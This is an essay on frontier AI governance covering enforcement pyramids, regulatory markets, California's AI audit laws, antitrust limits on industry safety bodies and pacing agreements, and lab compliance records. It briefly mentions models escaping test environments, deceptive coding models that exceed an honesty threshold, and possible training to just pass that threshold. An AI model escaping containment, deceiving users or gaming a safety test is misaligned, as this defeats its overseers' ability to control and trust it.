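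Starting with persuasion saves money and avoids antagonising managers who already want to comply. But Ayres and Braithwaite hold that persuasion works because harsher penalties stand behind it. A company that would gain $100 million by ignoring a warning will ignore it if the only consequence is a $20 million fine. If continued defiance also carries a 30 per cent chance of a suspension costing $1 billion, the expected cost of resistance rises to $320 million. A company that can see this will comply when warned, so the regulator may never have to suspend anyone.

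A regulator also needs the penalties in the middle of the pyramid. If all it can do is close a company down, it is nearly as weak as a regulator with no penalties, because no government will close a large employer over a late report and the company knows it. The graduated penalties in Ostrom's villages resemble the lower part of the pyramid, and the state adds penalties at the top that members cannot escape by resigning.

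Ayres and Braithwaite also describe "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules and the government approves them and punishes breaches. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is fairly close to this. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). But each company decides much of what its framework contains, so a cautious lab may set itself stricter rules than a reckless one.

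The pyramid is best suited to breaches that recur and do limited damage, because the regulator learns from the company's response to each one whether to escalate. It protects less well against a catastrophic first breach. For some AI risks, a regulator would probably have to start higher up the pyramid, for example by requiring approval before a company trains a certain kind of model.

### Regulatory markets

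A regulator also needs to understand what it is regulating. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to bring in private expertise. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a ceiling on the risk that a model helps someone build a bioweapon, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. These regulators compete on price and on the quality of their methods, while the government checks their results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

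Under this system, a lab could change its regulator but could not go without one. This removes the easy exit that limits the penalties a private body can impose. It also creates a new danger that labs will choose the most lenient regulator and that regulators will relax their rules to attract them.

The government therefore has to notice when a private regulator is too lenient, but disasters are too rare to reveal this. Suppose a lax regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1 per cent chance. After five years, the lax regulator would still have a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, against 99.5 per cent for the strict one. Officials would have to judge regulators by more frequent events, such as near misses and small incidents, which the labs would need to report promptly.

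### From theory to law

California has enacted much of this design but does not require labs to take part. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for choosing them and the procedures for removing them, for instance over a conflict of interest. A lab may pay its verifier a market rate but may not tie the payment to the result. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verifier, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. The sponsor's announcement, Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary.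 A lab's clearest incentive to take part is that an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from a model.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of an AI company's compliance with state law must be on a public registry. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The successive digests in CalMatters show that earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, while the enacted law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Auditors who hope to join a lab soon after auditing it therefore still have a reason to please it.

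In November a panel that included Hadfield helped the state draft recommendations to fill the largest gaps. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The panel also wants California to consider assigning evaluators to labs, which would weaken the commercial pressure that Saurous described. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.

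An emergency shutdown order would be the most severe sanction in California's proposed enforcement pyramid. Officials could issue one on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to halt it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order could stop a disaster in progress but would be no use against a company that skips a test, so ordinary breaches would still need fines or other lesser penalties.

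The closest federal equivalent is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A federal under secretary would license and oversee the verifiers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), and the largest developers would have to submit to the verifiers' review. Fathom, which supports the bill, describes a market nearly identical to Hadfield and Clark's scheme, in which competing verifiers all answer to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk.

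The bill's reporting provisions carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, the fine for one continuing violation would take 500 days to reach $500 million, the sum needed to deter a $100 million breach in the earlier example. Fines for several simultaneous violations would reach that sum sooner. The fine alone may still grow too slowly to deter a lab that expects the race to end within a year or two.

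The bill's effect on state law is still disputed. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. An outline Trahan released on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, but the full revised text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

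Australia plans to have a new regulator enforce its rules, with technical help from its AI Safety Institute. Every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, or face "significant penalties". A government has some power over foreign labs because it controls access to its market, but Australia's market is small, and a lab could leave if the rules became expensive.

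| Measure | Must labs accept outside checks? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | No | Law, with criteria for verifiers due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 | No, but their auditors must register | Law, with registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| California recommendations | Yes | Advice that needs new legislation |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for the largest developers | Pending in the House, under revision |
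| Australian plan | Yes | Announced on 10 November, with no draft bill, thresholds or start date |

Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up both California laws, and his successor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue incident reporting and shutdown powers. In Washington, divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. For now, no American law requires a frontier lab to hire one of these licensed verifiers.

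### Who wants the state involved

People who consider voluntary rules inadequate disagree about what should replace them. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Under their approach, a company could not continue advanced development in the meantime by following private standards.

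Amodei wants to regulate development without stopping it. In June he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally, as well as before release.
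2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing capabilities further.

Anthropic's conduct gives some idea of how much difference a law might make. The company plans to try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei would put into law. It may be testing the idea, but a lab that waits alone also loses time to its rivals, while a law would delay every lab. But Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, without a law requiring it.

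Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants what Amodei proposes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If he is right, companies can weaken the threat of government action that is supposed to make them follow private rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to the plan itself, arguing that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval might merely give dangerous work official permission. Their objection applies equally to licensed verifiers, whose tests depend on the same immature science.

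### A weak federal tester

Supporters of private rules can reply that the US government is not currently able to supervise AI companies. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A director who arrived in April lost the job within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

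Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or buried for political reasons. Others think closeness to the president might bring it more attention and money. Either way, a company could reasonably wonder whether a bad test result would lead to any action.

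This is a strong objection to relying on the current federal government, but it does not show that private rules can work without government backing. If the labs behave well partly because they fear regulation, an ineffective regulator weakens their private rules too. Licensing private verifiers would still require competent officials, since someone has to notice when a verifier is too lenient.

More money would help the centre, and a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Simpler rules would also help, because an official needs deep expertise to judge whether a model is safe but much less to check whether a company waited 60 days before using the model in research, as long as someone inside the company can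 see when that work began.

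## The cartel objection and the limits of antitrust law

Advocates of private enforcement and advocates of government enforcement both assume that the public gains when AI companies keep their agreements. Critics on the left and the right suspect instead that the market leaders will write rules that hold back smaller competitors and slow progress at customers' expense. If they are right, better enforcement would add to the harm. American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, grew out of a similar suspicion, and it restricts what a private safety body may do to a company that breaks its rules.

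### How safety rules could serve the market leaders

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Suppose a standards body required every lab to buy a similar service for $200 million a year. A lab with annual sales of $40 billion would spend 0.5 per cent of its revenue, while a challenger with sales of $400 million would spend half. If the rule drove the challenger out and protected $500 million of the leader's yearly profit, the leader would be $300 million a year better off, even if the evaluations made nobody safer.

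The body could exempt small companies, but then they would also lack its approval, which would hurt them if large customers or insurers came to expect it. Some rules would also favour one kind of product. For example, a requirement to monitor how people use a model after release would be almost impossible for the developer of an open model to meet, since the model runs on other people's computers.

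A pacing agreement, in which labs limit how fast they increase their models' capabilities, could be profitable for them even if AI were harmless. Labs spend heavily on new models partly to avoid falling behind one another. If they slowed down together, they would save some of that money, while customers would wait longer for better products. An outsider therefore can't tell from the agreement alone whether the labs made it out of concern about AI or to avoid competing.

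Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express. Gomez has a commercial interest too, because such rules might burden smaller companies like Cohere. Andrew Ferguson, who has no such stake, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. Mondaq reports that he told a Washington audience that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", business slang for protecting an established company from challengers.

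Critics on the left share the suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in the subtitle of their Washington Monthly essay, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) gives a more detailed critique, accepting that Amodei's fears are sincere but arguing that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Karpf also predicts that without government enforcement the evaluators will become too close to the labs, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did to Enron. The founders of a private body could thus write rules that are too lenient on themselves and that their challengers can't afford to follow.

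The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* connects these worries to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Stigler was writing about public regulation, so his theory gives no reason to expect a government regulator to resist capture better than a private one. It is therefore worth asking who will write the tests under either arrangement.

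### Three abuses of private standards

The US Supreme Court has heard several cases in which companies accused their competitors of misusing a safety standard.

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. It sought approval from the American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners. The association tested the burner twice and withheld its seal of approval both times. Radiant alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the tests followed no objective standard, and that competitors influenced the results. It also alleged that the utilities refused to supply gas for unapproved burners, which made its burner useless to buyers. Lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), holding that a joint refusal of this kind was illegal in itself.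 The Court ruled on Radiant's allegations alone, so the decision does not establish that anyone rigged the tests.

The facts in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) are clearer. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and it had won an important customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped write a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. The chairman then drafted the society's reply, which implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to win customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, although the society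 had gained nothing from the scheme.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote by the National Fire Protection Association on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside a building. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. It failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, but the Supreme Court held that Allied could be liable for the harm the code itself did to plastic conduit in the market. The Court did not extend this liability to harm from the state and local laws that copied the code.

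All three organisations did real safety work, which made their approval worth manipulating. Companies would have the same incentive to manipulate SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, and its field is smaller. Few people can write tests for frontier models, and many of them work for a company that would have to take the tests. *Hydrolevel* at least gives such a body a financial reason to supervise its committees.

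### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first prove an agreement, so a lab that delays a model on its own initiative does not violate section 1, even if its rivals then independently decide to do the same.

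Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. Some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning in themselves. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors made such an agreement, the competitors cannot defend it by pointing to good motives or results.

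Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, perhaps by making possible a product none of them could offer alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

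The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can sue AI companies over agreements to enforce shared safety rules. A private plaintiff that wins receives three times its losses, and a single defendant may have to pay the whole amount. If an agreement cost customers $100 million, the companies in it could owe $300 million plus the plaintiffs' legal fees.

By 20 September 2026, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs will probably have trouble proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme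 Court held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough, and executives who publicly endorse a rival's essay may only share its opinion. Even so, the suit means the labs have to consider private plaintiffs as well as federal officials.

### Incident data and common tests

Competitors can usually share technical information about dangers. If a lab reports how a model escaped its test environment, other labs can block the same route without learning anything about the first lab's prices or customers. Felstead expects courts to uphold most safety cooperation of this kind under the rule of reason.

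An incident report carries more antitrust risk when it also discloses a release date, a training budget or a model's unreleased abilities. Labs that know one another's schedules can slow down together without a formal agreement. An independent body could reduce this danger by collecting the reports, removing commercial details and passing on only what other labs need to protect themselves. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April 2026 that his staff monitored information-sharing among AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

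Common test standards are also usually lawful. They can even strengthen competition by letting customers compare models they can't test themselves. But AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences when a competitor's model can clear it. A lab whose models are good at refusing to help with bioweapons but bad at refusing to hack would gain from a test that focused on bioweapons.

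The three Supreme Court cases suggest some precautions. The body could publish its criteria, let any developer submit a model, give votes to people outside the industry and send appeals to reviewers who don't work for a competitor. Leaving labs free to release a model that had failed would also reduce the legal risk. If labs promised not to release such a model, the standard would restrict output instead of only providing information, but without that promise it would do much less to prevent a disaster.

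### When a group may punish

A standards body may try to punish a company that breaks its rules by asking members to stop dealing with that company. Lawyers call this a group boycott or a concerted refusal to deal. The Supreme Court has allowed some such refusals and condemned others.

The Fashion Originators' Guild had much of the means of enforcement that AI agreements lack. American dress designers and textile makers formed it in the 1930s to stop the copying of their designs. Its investigators visited shops to look for copies, its tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy, and its members refused to supply shops that sold copies. More than 12,000 retailers had agreed to cooperate. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld an order to end the scheme. It called the guild an "extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals, and held that the boycott would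 be unlawful even if copying designs was a legal wrong.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms, which relied on them, and refused to explain why. The Court said that such an order would ordinarily be illegal *per se*. A federal statute required the exchange to police its members, which could have justified the order, but the exchange lost because it had given the firms no notice of the charges and no chance to answer them. SAFA has no comparable statute, so it could not use this justification even if it held a hearing.

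The most favourable precedent for a private AI body is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A bulk-buying cooperative of about a hundred office-supply retailers expelled a member without notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that a business needed in order to compete. Otherwise a court had to weigh the effects on competition, and the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal.

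This rule creates a problem for the labs because expulsion deters only if membership is valuable. The closer membership comes to being essential for competing, the closer expulsion comes to being illegal *per se*. Cutting off a company's access to computing power would hurt it badly and probably bring a lawsuit, whereas a newsletter could be withheld lawfully but without hurting the company. SAFA's founders lead their market and one of them, Google, sells computing power to other AI companies, so a court would examine an expulsion much more closely than the one in the stationers' case.

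Antitrust law may not require a fair hearing, but a body that publishes its evidence and lets the accused company respond can more easily show that it acted on a safety breach and not on a rival's complaint.

### Pacing agreements and the safety defence

A pacing agreement carries the greatest legal risk because it is formally an agreement among competitors to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would view a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own schedule. The second promise is legally safer, but it leaves every lab free to develop AI as fast as it wants.

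Felstead applies antitrust law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a dangerous test result at one lab leads several labs to pause. In the purely voluntary version, each lab decides for itself under public pressure, which raises little antitrust concern. In a second version, the labs sign a contract to pause, which a court could condemn *per se*. In a third, each lab signs a separate contract with a common auditor, whose independence might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. But a failure at one lab would still stop work at another, so the contracts together might amount to an agreement among the labs. If the law requires the pause, the antitrust problem disappears because the labs are obeying a statute, which is not a conspiracy.

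A voluntary pause by AI companies is lawful mainly because it binds nobody. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) observes that commitments, notification, verification and penalties for breaking it make a pause more likely to work, but also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

Labs would reply that they were preventing a catastrophe. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes this a weak defence. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public, which is plausible for projects such as bridges. The Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to make an exception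 for their industry.

A lab can still defend a common safety test by arguing that it helps customers choose safer models, which benefits competition. The usual argument for a pacing agreement, that competition itself is too dangerous, is much harder to make. Most of the people at risk from a runaway AI system are not its customers, and the rule of reason has no obvious way to account for harm to them.

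A court might treat frontier AI differently from engineering contracts. Felstead suggests that judges could be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a dangerous test result, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. Courts also sometimes decline to apply the *per se* rule when an arrangement is unfamiliar or a product could not exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for instance, must agree on the rules of the game. But labs can build and sell models without agreeing to slow down, so the comparison with sport does not help them much. No court has yet ruled on an AI pacing agreement, and a cautious lawyer would advise a lab not to risk being the first defendant.

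European law poses a similar problem. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, the competition lawyer Huijts concludes that carefully structured talks on safety standards may be lawful under Article 101 of the EU's main treaty, provided they don't obstruct new entrants.

### What the existing shelters leave exposed

Congress and the antitrust agencies have created several forms of protection for companies that cooperate. None was designed for frontier AI.

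The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC pays only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit. In the earlier example, this would reduce the labs' liability from $300 million to $100 million. Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of a member's products, and generally excludes those that restrict a member's other research. A pacing agreement would impose one or both restrictions. Felstead proposes amending the Act to cover safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

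A 2004 statute extended similar protection to organisations that develop standards, including when they test products against those standards. Such an organisation must be open, balance the interests of those affected, offer due process and appeals, and work by consensus. SAFA might not meet these conditions if its three founders keep control. The statute protects the organisation but not the participating companies, so a lab that manipulated a test could still face triple damages.

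Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a proposed plan. The department may say that it does not intend to challenge the plan, say that it might, or decline to state its intentions. A favourable letter would help show that a safety body had acted in good faith, and a lab could request one without waiting for Congress. But the letter would cover only the plan the companies described, and private plaintiffs and states could still sue.

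In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to violate antitrust law. The statement is a good model for sharing incident reports, but Mondaq notes that it offers little protection for discussions of release dates, capabilities or the speed of development. Like a business review letter, it also does not bind private plaintiffs.

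In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their broader guidance on collaboration among competitors. In February 2026 they began an inquiry into replacing it, but they had issued nothing by July, according to AI Central. The old guidelines would not have protected the leading labs anyway. Their main safe harbour covered companies with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less, and the safe harbour for research required at least three comparable independent efforts outside the group.

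### The request for a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging", and The Indian Express quotes him as asking the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver.

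The two men were probably discussing different things. The talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Amodei, however, also wanted limits on the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

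Most officials who responded were unsympathetic. Ferguson, who said he was speaking personally, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI and offered to meet any lab with a concern. As of 17 September, no lab had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This weakens the claim that legal uncertainty was holding the labs back, although the essay that began the dispute had been published less than a week earlier.

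David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down without a waiver. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post, which calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and accuses them of wanting to form a cartel. Sacks is right that either company may slow down alone. But he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and such an agreement between two dominant competitors could violate section 1.

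Two former enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Their position is persuasive for incident reports and common tests, but it does not help labs that believe the danger comes from the speed of the AI race.

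Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower measure that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Supporters sought to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The proposal covers only information sharing, so it would not authorise a boycott or a slowdown.

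The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed antitrust experts and found that almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The most common view was that existing law was adequate but official guidance would help. One respondent warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks labs have more room to cooperate than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

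The White House Accord does not settle the antitrust question, although its signatories agreed to meet regularly and the president signed it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of scheming to raise petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved it. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant it. Trump's support makes the federal government less likely to sue while he is in office, but state attorneys general and consumers could still do so.

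### Sanctions a private AI body could impose

A private AI body could lawfully impose several punishments, but the mild ones are much safer than the severe ones.

| Sanction | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Publishing a finding that a lab broke a rule | Low risk if the finding is accurate and the body treats all labs alike |
| Refusing or withdrawing a safety label | Usually lawful if the criteria are objective and a lab can still sell without the label |
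| Charging a fine that members agreed to in advance | Probably lawful if the rule behind it is lawful |
| Expelling a lab or cutting it off from shared information | Usually judged by its effects, but risky if the lab needs the benefit to compete |
| Organising members or suppliers to refuse business to a lab | High risk, especially if they control computing power or another necessity |
| Ordering a lab to stop training or delay a release | High risk if competitors have agreed to obey such orders |

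The body could still have some influence over suppliers without organising a boycott. A company acting alone is generally free to choose its customers, so a cloud provider or an insurer could read a published finding and decide for itself to drop the lab. But if the body told suppliers what to do, or the suppliers promised one another to act together, a court could treat the result as a boycott. A lawful body would therefore have to publish its evidence without knowing whether anyone would act on it.

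## How AI companies have kept their promises so far

If publishing a finding is the safest penalty for a private body to impose, compliance with its rules depends on how much companies care about their reputations. AI companies have worked under roughly that arrangement since 2023. They made public promises and outsiders checked what they could, but for most of that time nobody could fine a company for breaking a promise.

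### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the fifteen companies that made promises to the Biden administration in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. The eight commitments are loosely worded, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if documents it had released by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

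OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple came last with four (13 per cent). The average was 53 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, but they include the largest developers, which had more staff and more reason to publish.

Companies did best where openness also helped them sell their models. For example, all sixteen reported what their models could do. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average score was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but it cannot exceed 21 per cent because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.) Only Anthropic described a programme for catching insiders who might steal weights.

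A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A high score also can't show that a company acted because of its promise, since it might have done the same things anyway.

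The study is still useful evidence about reputation, because journalists and customers can react only to what they can see. At eleven companies, they could not tell whether model weights were well protected or not protected at all.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025 was much easier to check. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

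Some of the ten had published something. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, written when xAI had only a draft, lists frameworks from eleven of the twenty companies that had signed by then. Nvidia later became the twelfth. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counted eight companies that still had not honoured the commitment in November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework in the summer of 2026.

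All the leading American labs published the documents they had pledged, so the pledge had some effect on the companies that drew the most public attention. But publishing a document is about the easiest thing a safety agreement can require, and two-fifths of the signatories still had not published one nine months after the deadline. Stelling and colleagues also found many of the commitments in the documents too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept them.

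### The AI Safety Index

The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a campaign group, but seven outside experts assigned the grades. They assessed nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | White House indicators met by the end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
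|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Google | 77% | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F |

Anthropic, the best performer, earned a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, the highest grade any company received in that area. As in the White House study, the graders relied mainly on what companies chose to disclose, and the institute could not verify the companies' claims.

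Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, partly because of a fuller safety framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so the law is at least as good an explanation for Meta's improvement as its earlier bad grades.

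### Disputes over what a promise meant

xAI brought only a draft to the Seoul deadline, and much of it consisted of placeholders. It released a more complete framework in August 2025, six months late. That version contained an unusually clear rule, according to Model Republic, which publishes the Midas Project's research. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent.

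xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Model Republic considers this backwards, because a coding agent acts on computer systems and may do more damage by deceiving its user than a chatbot would. xAI's next disputed model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. The company may have trained it to meet the rule, which would be a small success for written thresholds, or it may have been lucky.

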